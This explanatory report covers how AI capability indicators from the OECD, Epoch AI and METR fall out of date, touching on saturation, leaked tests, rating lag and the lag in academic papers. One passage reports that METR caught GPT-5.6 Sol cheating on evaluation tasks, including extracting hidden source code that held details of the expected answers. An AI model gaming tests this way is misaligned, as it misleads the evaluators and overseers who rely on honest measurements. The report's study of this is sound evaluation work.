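# Keeping AI capability indicators up to date as new models are released

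## What is a capability indicator, and how does it go out of date?

An AI capability indicator is a published measure that rates what AI systems can do on a scale, based on test results, expert judgement or both. Researchers use these indicators to follow the progress of AI, companies use them to choose between models, and governments use them to judge which human tasks a machine could take over. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes its own indicator. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* points out that the European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities. Every indicator describes AI at a particular date, but developers now release frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available) every few weeks. A new model can exceed a published rating, make a test too easy or reach the top of the whole scale.

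In an invented example, an institute writes 50 mathematics problems and awards a point only for an exactly correct answer. The problems and this scoring rule together are a benchmark. A model that solves 19 of the problems has a score of 38%. Because that number means little to an outsider, the institute also defines a scale of five levels, from school arithmetic to original research, and decides that a score above one third belongs to level 4. The model's rating is then "Level 4, as of 1 March". The indicator consists of the scale, the evidence behind it, the rule for converting evidence into a level, and the dated ratings.

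### Three kinds of indicator

Some indicators are scales whose levels experts set by judgement. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025, cover nine domains of human ability, such as language, creativity and problem-solving, with five levels in each. A group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists linked benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 researchers reviewed the work. In the beta, large language models were at level 3 for language but only level 1 for problem-solving, where older symbolic programs reached level 2. A policymaker can read such a scale without knowing any of the benchmarks. But because only five levels cover the range from the simplest systems to full human ability, a model can improve a great deal without moving up a level.

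The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a statistical fit to the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the overlaps in these scores to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The fit now includes 59 benchmarks and produces values for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch chose the units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between values are meaningful. A single index also hides how a model's ability varies across areas. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable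 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

Other measures rest on one suite of tasks that a single organisation built for the purpose. The best known is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each task's length is the time that skilled people need to complete it. A model's time horizon, as Ho and colleagues explain it, is the length of the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. It is given in minutes or hours, which makes it easy to understand. But once a model completes nearly every task in the suite, METR can't tell how much longer a task the model could complete. The time horizon still agrees fairly well with the fitted capability estimates. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the two on about 60% of the models METR had evaluated and checked it on the rest, where the capability estimates accounted for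 about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### Three faults and their repairs

An indicator's top rating may stay the same for months because nobody has rated the newest models, because the scale no longer separates the best models, or because something is wrong with the tests. People often treat these as one problem, but each needs a different fix.

Missing ratings are the simplest case. In the example, a developer releases a better model on 2 March and the institute's table still shows the old one. The OECD's beta edition had this gap when it was published. Its ratings covered systems only up to the end of 2024, and it left "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, to the next edition. The Level 1 rating for language models in problem-solving therefore describes the systems of 2024. The institute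 fixes this kind of gap with a rating refresh, in which it rates the new models without changing the scale.

Refreshing an indicator does not help when the best models have bunched together on its scale. If three rival models each solve 49 of 50 problems, a fourth will probably solve 49 too. This problem, called saturation, follows from the shape of the curve that relates capability to score. Epoch AI fits such a curve to every benchmark in its index, and the curves are almost flat near 0% and 100%, so models of very different capability get similar scores. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both be likely to ace WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. They also note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

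A saturated indicator needs a scale revision, which means harder tasks, further levels or new weights. The need can arise almost immediately. In November 2026, three models scored 79, 78 and 75 on a robotics test from the company Artificial Analysis that was still at version 0.1. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) mentions that staff were already adding harder tasks.

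Defective or leaked tests produce wrong scores even when the ratings are recent and the scale is well designed. Errors usually lower scores. If ten of the institute's 50 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 80%, and AI appears to have hit a limit. The June 2026 revision described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

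Leaked test problems push scores up, because a model trained on them may recall the answers. One way to check for a leak is to compare a model's score on problems its developer could have seen with its score on problems the developer could not have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI uses to test models in Tier 4, the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, but the comparison uses too few problems to rule out much. When a test turns out to be faulty, its maintainers fix or remove the bad tasks and rescore the models, including old ones. This corrects the evidence, and the levels themselves can stay the same.

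A wrong diagnosis can do damage. If models stall at 80% and the institute rewrites its levels when it only needed ten new answer keys, it loses comparison with earlier years unnecessarily. If it keeps refreshing a saturated scale, the published scores stay flat and readers may conclude that progress has ended. And if leaked problems have raised every model's score to 98%, the institute may declare that the models have mastered a skill they do not have.

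Updating an indicator does not settle whether it measures what its readers care about. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. That includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index, whose ratings were about as current as ratings can be.

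### How fast the frontier moves

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from Claude 3 Opus through June 2026, a period of about 28 months, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, o1's, lasted 98 days, and GPT-5's lasted 61. The gains from one leader to the next have also become smaller as they have become more frequent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

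The count of leaders is less certain than it looks because some of the differences between them are small. Epoch counts any rise in the estimate as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It also bases the count on current estimates, which may differ from those made at the time. In June 2026, first place depended on the edition of the ranking. ProPakistani reported Epoch's ranking with Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, while the data behind Epoch's count of leaders put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00. The confidence interval around each of those values is more than ten points wide. Epoch thinks several leads would become moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The lead would then change somewhat less often, but an annual edition would still miss several leaders.

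Model releases did not slow in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, went to the top of Epoch's index, and by November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which the small technology site compiled from vendors' announcements, lists eight new models between 9 and 18 November: three from Google, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one from Alibaba.

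The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines a range of evaluations into one number. On 13 November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65. Four days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second the same day, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. A table of leading models finalized on 8 November would have been missing both of the top two by 17 November.

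### How long a benchmark lasts

Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction; Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range of one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a well-documented case of this, even though its creators tried hard to make it last. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, some of which can take experts weeks to solve.

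*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that when the tier launched in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that October, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026. In September 2026, about 14 months after the tier's launch, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and called the tier saturated. The 98% is the developer's own figure, and Epoch corrected the problems between the first and last scores, so those scores rest on somewhat different tests, but neither point changes the order of magnitude.

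Scores rose by about 32 percentage points in the first eight months and 60 in the next six. That fits Epoch's curves, which start flat, turn steep and flatten again. It also means that a benchmark is useful for less time than it takes to saturate. In July 2025 most of the leading models scored zero on Tier 4, so it could not separate them, and by September 2026 it had almost no room left to separate the best. Tier 4 was useful as an indicator for perhaps a year.

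Epoch already has a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. It is hard to say whether this benchmark will last longer than Tier 4. Mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, which is some reason to expect that it will, but the low first score is no evidence either way, because the first score on Tier 4 was low too.

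### Fresh tests against a stable scale

New benchmarks are needed as old ones become less useful, and they arrive quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun to track nine more benchmarks in the previous month and then another 13, seven of which are also used in its index. The index had started with nearly 40 benchmarks.

These changes keep an indicator relevant, but they also threaten comparison over time, which is what makes an indicator more than a league table. If the institute in the example replaces its 50 problems with harder ones, its best model's score may drop from 98% to 30% even though the model hasn't changed. If it keeps the old problems, scores stay comparable with earlier years but have almost no room to rise. A company choosing a model this month can accept a break in the series, but a ministry that wants to know how fast AI is catching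 up with its workforce needs scores it can compare across years.

Epoch's index shows how hard it is to keep scores stable while adding new results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as new benchmarks are added. Epoch AI now says it may revisit these two values. It also fits all the data together, so new results for other models can change a model's score even if that model hasn't been retested. One Epoch table gives GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, a score of 138.81, and another gives it 140.85. Differences in how the two tables group a model's settings may explain part of this gap. Still, the gap is about as large as the two points that separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the index.

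The levels on a level scale stay the same until someone rewrites them, so the scale does not drift in this way. When someone does rewrite them, the break is harder to see. Suppose the OECD's experts raise the requirements for level 3 in language, and language models are still rated level 3 in the next edition. The models have improved, perhaps by a lot, but a reader who compares only the two ratings will conclude that nothing changed.

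## How long after a model's release does its rating appear?

The rating lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of its rating, ranges from zero days to more than a year. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI released it. METR went more than six months that year without adding a model to its time-horizon chart, and an annual indicator can leave a model unrated for 18 months. Testing takes up only part of the lag, and the rest is spent waiting for access to the model, a developer's approval or the indicator's next edition.

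### The steps of a rating

METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to rate a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR may not start immediately, because it has limited capacity and tends to prioritise evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. It skips some releases altogether.

METR's staff first arrange access to the model. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and debug an interface that may behave in unfamiliar ways. For an open model, which anyone can download and run, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and retains no data, because METR keeps its tasks private.

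Staff then choose a harness, the software and tools the model will work through, and test the model with it on a small set of practice tasks. They fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability, such as a tool that returns an error. Getting a model to show its best performance in this way is called elicitation. An evaluator who skips it can publish sooner, but the score may be too low.

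To test a model, METR runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and staff have to restart runs.

Scoring takes time because METR checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and whether it cheated. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR calculates the result.

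GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, shows how much can depend on this review. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these values robust, so it had no usable rating even after finishing the test. Lee reports that Epoch's index puts the same model at 162.

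Some evaluators also need permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. Such a review still adds a step that the evaluator does not control.

Changing the tests creates further work, because the old models need new ratings too. When METR moved to its current task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had rated on the previous one (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, and some models were so far from the frontier at release that new estimates would hardly have affected the trend.

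Epoch AI has less to do for each result, because a benchmark of questions with fixed answers doesn't need a team of reviewers to look for cheating in runs that last for hours. Its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes an overhaul of its testing software, after which Epoch expected to add many results on the day of a model's release. Epoch runs its tests with Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government, and stores every prompt, response and score. However, Epoch needs more than one benchmark result to give a model a value on its index.

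The first scores usually come from the developer and need careful reading. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's launch-day claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. OpenAI also compared Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Fable at its maximum. The claim may well be right, but an independent evaluator would want to resolve such differences before rating the model, which takes time.

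### When the clock starts

The lag depends on what counts as release. Developers often use a model themselves before offering it to selected outsiders, and they may offer it to those outsiders before making it available to everyone. A rating can therefore appear after one of these dates but before another.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the first day of restricted access and 13 days before public release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began that day with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026) gives 9 July as the date of public release. Artificial Analysis had also rated the model by then, and OpenAI's announcement of the general release cited the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence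 Index, which was within one point of Claude Fable 5's.

Lags are much longer when measured from the start of a model's internal use. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research and development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is a rough self-assessment, but it suggests that employees were using the model for serious work while outsiders could not test it.

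Anthropic keeps an in-house version of Epoch's index. METR used it to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. So Anthropic could measure its progress while the public indicators covered only the models it had chosen to release.

A model rated on its release day may already have been in use inside its developer. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before its release, citing the model's system card. Artificial Analysis's lag of zero days is correct for customers, who could not have bought the model earlier. A government worried about what a model might do inside the company that built it should count from first internal use, but developers seldom publish that date.

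### The lags on record

METR logs the date of each addition to its chart, so its lags are easy to calculate. The table compares selected entries with the models' release dates and adds later cases from METR and two other evaluators. A negative lag means the rating appeared before the model's release.

| Evaluator | Model | Public release | Rating published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
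| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| METR | OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| METR | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| METR | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| METR | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
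| METR | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Tested in March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 38 to 68 after the test |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 (no robust value) | −13 |
| METR | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 78 |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | By 18 November 2026 | At most 1 |

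The last row is based on Hong, who counted GPT-6.2 Astra among the top two models on Epoch's index a day after the model launched.

METR needed early access to publish its reports on the day of a model's release. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, including the reports on o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report on Claude Opus 5.5, another partnership, came out on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. METR evaluated DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement, and that took more than six weeks. The report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also a partnership, but it appeared 39 days after the release.

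Most of the positive lags in the table are longer than the one to two weeks that METR gives as the minimum for an evaluation. The log does not record the reason for the extra time. Limited capacity is a likely cause, since METR rated Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a day of each other after waits of very different lengths.

The table also makes METR look faster than it was, because models that METR never rated have no lag to include. In mid-August 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 was a serious omission, since its Pro version had been at or near the top of Epoch's index in June. As of 6 October, the last logged update to METR's page was from 8 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

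The pause probably had more to do with the tests than with a shortage of staff. In its May update, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in June it failed to get a robust value for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next update came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, but OpenAI had already released Astra's successor by then.

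When a rating is missing, people estimate one. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has rated, a gain of about five points on Epoch's index went with a doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house index in a similar way and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

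Naam thinks such numbers are misleading. He calculates that the task lengths estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models complete at the same success rate in the company's own research work. For Google, the ratio is 41. Part of this gap arises because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so an earlier rating from METR would not have closed it. But an estimate from another index relies on the old relationship between the two scales, and only a test can show whether that relationship still holds for the new model.

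### What editions add to the lag

Artificial Analysis and Epoch can add a model at any time. An indicator published in editions has a cut-off date for new evidence in each edition. Let *D* be the processing delay, the time from the cut-off date to publication, and let *P* be the interval between editions.

On the day an edition appears, its evidence is *D* old. The next edition replaces it after a time *P*, when the evidence is *D + P* old. The age rises steadily in between, so on average a reader finds evidence that is *D + P/2* old.

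If an annual indicator takes six months to process its evidence, close to the delay of the OECD's beta edition, that evidence is 6 months old at publication, 18 months old just before the next edition, and 12 months old on average.

These ages can be converted into capability. The best score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. By the rule of thumb Naam describes, that equals three doublings of the time horizon a year, which matches the doubling time of about four months in METR's original chart.

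| Moment | Age of the evidence | Distance behind the frontier on Epoch's index | Growth in the time horizon since the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 6 months | 7.5 points | about 3 times |
| Average | 12 months | 15 points | 8 times |
| Just before the next edition | 18 months | 22.5 points | about 23 times |

By the day before its next edition, the indicator is more than 20 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. The conversion assumes steady growth, which is only roughly true because new models raise the top score in steps.

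The same formula gives the rating lag of an individual model. If a developer releases a model the day before the cut-off date and the authors manage to include it, its rating appears after *D*, or six months. A model released the day after the cut-off date is not included until the next one, so its rating appears after *D + P*, or 18 months. At the recent pace, about 11 models would take the lead on Epoch's index in those 18 months.

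Cutting processing time by a month lowers the average age of the evidence twice as much as cutting the time between editions by a month, because the formula halves *P* but not *D*. If the example indicator appeared every three months and still took six months to process, its evidence would be six to nine months old, and seven and a half months old on average. More frequent editions mainly help people who read the indicator shortly before the next edition is due.

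The International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI capabilities and risks written for policymakers, ran into this problem in its first year. The first edition appeared in January 2025. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who helped write the report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an update before the second edition. Since the beginning of the year, the leading systems' scores had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath. The first edition had treated reasoning models as a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October all the major general-purpose models were trained the way reasoning models are.

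### The lag in academic papers

Experts who rate AI for an indicator often rely on published studies, which lag behind the newest models. If the studies a panel reads were already out of date at the cut-off, its evidence is older than *D* suggests.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far papers that test language models lag behind the frontier. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303. They kept the 18,574 that were peer-reviewed or posted on a recognised preprint server, tested at least one named language model on an applied task (for instance in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning), and gave a numerical result. They excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models. They had a language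 model screen the titles and abstracts, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. They estimate that the search caught about 60% of the relevant papers.

Each paper's gap is the difference in score on Epoch's index between the highest-scoring model it tested and the highest-scoring model publicly available when the researchers ran their test. This measure is lenient because it counts only the best model when a paper tests several.

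The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months of progress at 15 points a year. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

Even if researchers always tested models that were eight months old, the gap in points would widen whenever the frontier sped up, so this growth does not prove that researchers have become slower. But Gringras and Salahshoor mention a separate study, by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, that measured the delay in time. Across 11,628 records on language models in medicine, it also found a widening lag between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication. The delay itself therefore seems to be growing, at least in medicine.

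Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the main models in papers published in April 2023 scored, on average, 7.64 points below that month's frontier. By April 2026, the gap had grown to 22.46 points, almost exactly how far an annual indicator with a six-month processing delay falls behind the frontier just before its next edition.

The median of 10.45 is less reliable than the sample size suggests, because it depends on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 877 of the 4,757 papers with a readable full text (18.4%) give that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that state the date and whose model has an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

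One possible reason for the difference is that the assumed test dates are too late. If a team ran its test a year before publication, the 180-day rule compares its model with models that did not yet exist at the time and overstates the gap. At the recent rate of progress, this would explain the whole difference of about seven points only if the typical test took place five or six months earlier than assumed, nearly a year before publication. That is plausible for a slow journal but less so for a preprint.

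The other reason is that papers with a stated date are probably not typical. Researchers who record when they ran a test may also choose their model more carefully and may be more likely to name the exact version. Naming the version matters because many papers say only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they instead chose the version by date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

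Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers, as if their dates were unknown, would separate the two explanations. If their median rose to around ten, the assumed dates would explain the difference, and if it stayed near 3.5, the papers themselves would be different. Until this is checked, 10.45 is best read as an estimate that depends heavily on the assumed dates, and 3.52 as a better-dated result from an unusual 6% of the sample. Both are above zero, so both support the finding that the typical paper tests a model below the frontier.

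Part of the gap comes from the choice of model rather than from delay. A team that tested Claude 3 Sonnet on the day it came out was already behind, because Anthropic released the stronger Claude 3 Opus the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor call this tier lag. They count it when a stronger model from the same family was available at the time of the test and the two had come out within 90 days of each other, as with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They found tier lag in 4,014 papers. The rest of the gap is temporal lag, which arises because newer models have come out since the tested one.

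Faster publication would reduce the gap that opens after a test, but it would not help when a team chose the smaller model. The audit does not show why teams made that choice. Price and access are obvious possibilities, and a weaker model can be the right one to test if a hospital or school uses it. Generalising from that model is the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general.

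Even a paper on the newest and strongest model can understate the model's abilities if the researchers left its reasoning mode off or gave it no tools. Readers often can't tell, since only 21.2% of full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode disclose whether it was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. An expert who rates AI from a paper that omits these details may know which model failed a task but not whether it would have succeeded with a different setup.

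## How does the OECD plan to update its five-level scales, and what has it done so far?

The OECD scheduled the first update of its AI Capability Indicators for the beginning of 2026. In June 2026, the latest ratings on the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, were still those that experts had settled in November 2024. The OECD relies on expert review because its scales cover many abilities that have no good test. Expert review makes the scales harder to update than an index that Epoch AI can recalculate whenever new scores come in.

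### How the scales work

Level 1 on each scale stands for problems that AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval that Google Search performs. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The levels between them mark differences in kind, according to the OECD, and not just higher scores. The scales apply to all sorts of AI and robots. A rating describes the best that any existing system can do, so the system behind it may be a chatbot on one scale and a factory robot on another. The OECD's overview gives these ratings for November 2024:

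| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs for planning and checking |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
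| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

AI has to perform reliably at a level to receive that rating. In vision, the experts knew of a few systems with some level 4 abilities, but none was reliable enough, so the rating stayed at level 3.

The OECD words this rule in two ways in its 2025 report, *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. In the overview, it requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level. In the methods chapter, it writes that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although a single system may lack some. The wording matters for language models, which the experts put on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because the models had most of the level 3 abilities but reasoned poorly,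 made things up and could not learn as they went along. Having most of the abilities puts them at level 3, but a future panel that required all of them could lower the language rating to level 2 even though no model had become worse.

The OECD also treated borderline cases differently across scales. On the language scale, it gave language models on the threshold between two levels the higher one. For metacognition (the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning), the OECD's detailed chapter puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", but the overview lists level 2.

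The quality of the evidence varies widely between scales, and vision has some of the best. The OECD's experts sampled 120 vision applications from a database of more than 600 and found half of them at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component abilities, such as motion analysis, using their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT-4o's answers. Both exercises pointed to level 3 as the highest level of robust performance. For metacognition, the experts estimated how much self-monitoring each question in three existing benchmarks required and compared the models' results with those estimates. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark and social interaction has few, so the experts analysed well-known systems instead.

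For knowledge, learning and memory, they rated each system by what its design allows it to store, retrieve and learn. This method could make the rating slow to change. A new language model with the same basic design as its predecessor will tend to stay at level 3, even if it knows much more, because level 4 requires it to learn step by step from interacting with the world.

The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but many abilities at the upper levels have none, so the project uses expert judgement where tests are missing. It tested ways of collecting such judgements before it built the scales. Kalamova, an analyst on the project, describes two exploratory studies that used 13 work tasks from six occupations and two online surveys to assess AI and robotics.

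### Problem solving, level by level

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. They distinguish problems by the type of solution, the range of alternatives, the expert knowledge required and the difficulty of turning a situation into a structured problem. Most of the remaining difficulty for AI comes from the last two. At higher levels, people do less of this structuring for the system. The table pairs shortened versions of the OECD's level descriptions with invented examples from a hospital.

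| Level | What AI can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structured problems in precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints | A planner enters nurses, shifts and rules, and the system produces a timetable |
| 2 | Problems in the usual concepts of a field, including how a situation may change over time | From admissions, beds and lengths of stay, the system predicts how a winter surge will develop |
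| 3 | Problems in everyday language, including social and ethical ones | A manager writes that two nurses are ill and nobody should work a double shift, and the system works out the rest |
| 4 | Problems that the system must first identify in a complex social setting | The system notices that handovers fail because two colleagues avoid each other, and suggests what to do |
| 5 | Unstructured problems that span several fields and affect one another | The system helps to redesign a hospital's care while staffing, law and patients' trust all change |

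For each level, the OECD identified five to ten AI benchmarks, human tests that could become benchmarks, and example systems where any existed. It rated symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, at level 2. These programs plan logistics or check system designs better than any person can, but only within a narrow domain.

Language models did not fit a single level of the scale. They could take in a problem stated in ordinary language, which belongs to level 3, but the OECD judged them brittle and "more at level 1" in the kinds of problems they could solve. Socially interactive agents had the same split, with level 3 communication and level 1 problem solving.

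The overall rating of 2 therefore comes from the symbolic programs, and language models could rise from level 1 to level 2 without changing it. A ministry that looked only at the overall rating would miss that progress, although it matters a great deal whether the system at level 2 is a specialist's planning program or a chatbot that anyone can use.

### The announced plan

The OECD published the beta edition on 3 June 2025 and promised regular updates. Under its plan, staff monitor results on the benchmarks already on the scales and search the scientific literature for new ones to add. They then combine the evidence into statements about AI's current level, which the OECD's network of AI researchers and psychologists vets. The OECD gave itself the rest of 2025 to develop the method. The plan contains no fixed interval between later editions.

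Suppose a new language model does far better than its predecessors on a test of mathematical word problems. That score can start a review, but it cannot change a rating by itself. Level 3 of problem solving includes social and ethical reasoning as well as mathematical word problems, so staff would need evidence on those too. The experts would then have to decide whether the model performed reliably enough and across enough of the level.

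The OECD announced a public repository at the launch of the beta to help find tests. Researchers can submit any evaluation relevant to one of the scales, and the OECD and its experts decide whether it is suitable for a future update. The repository could save staff some searching, but it will contain only what researchers choose to submit.

For abilities without public benchmarks, the OECD plans a formal survey of experts, based on a University of Chicago panel that regularly asks economists for their views. The OECD intended to recruit the experts in 2025 and survey them monthly from 2026. They would comment on key statements about AI's capabilities, which could give early warning of progress on something previously too hard for AI. Other expert groups would study research plans in the field to identify possible breakthroughs, also starting in 2026.

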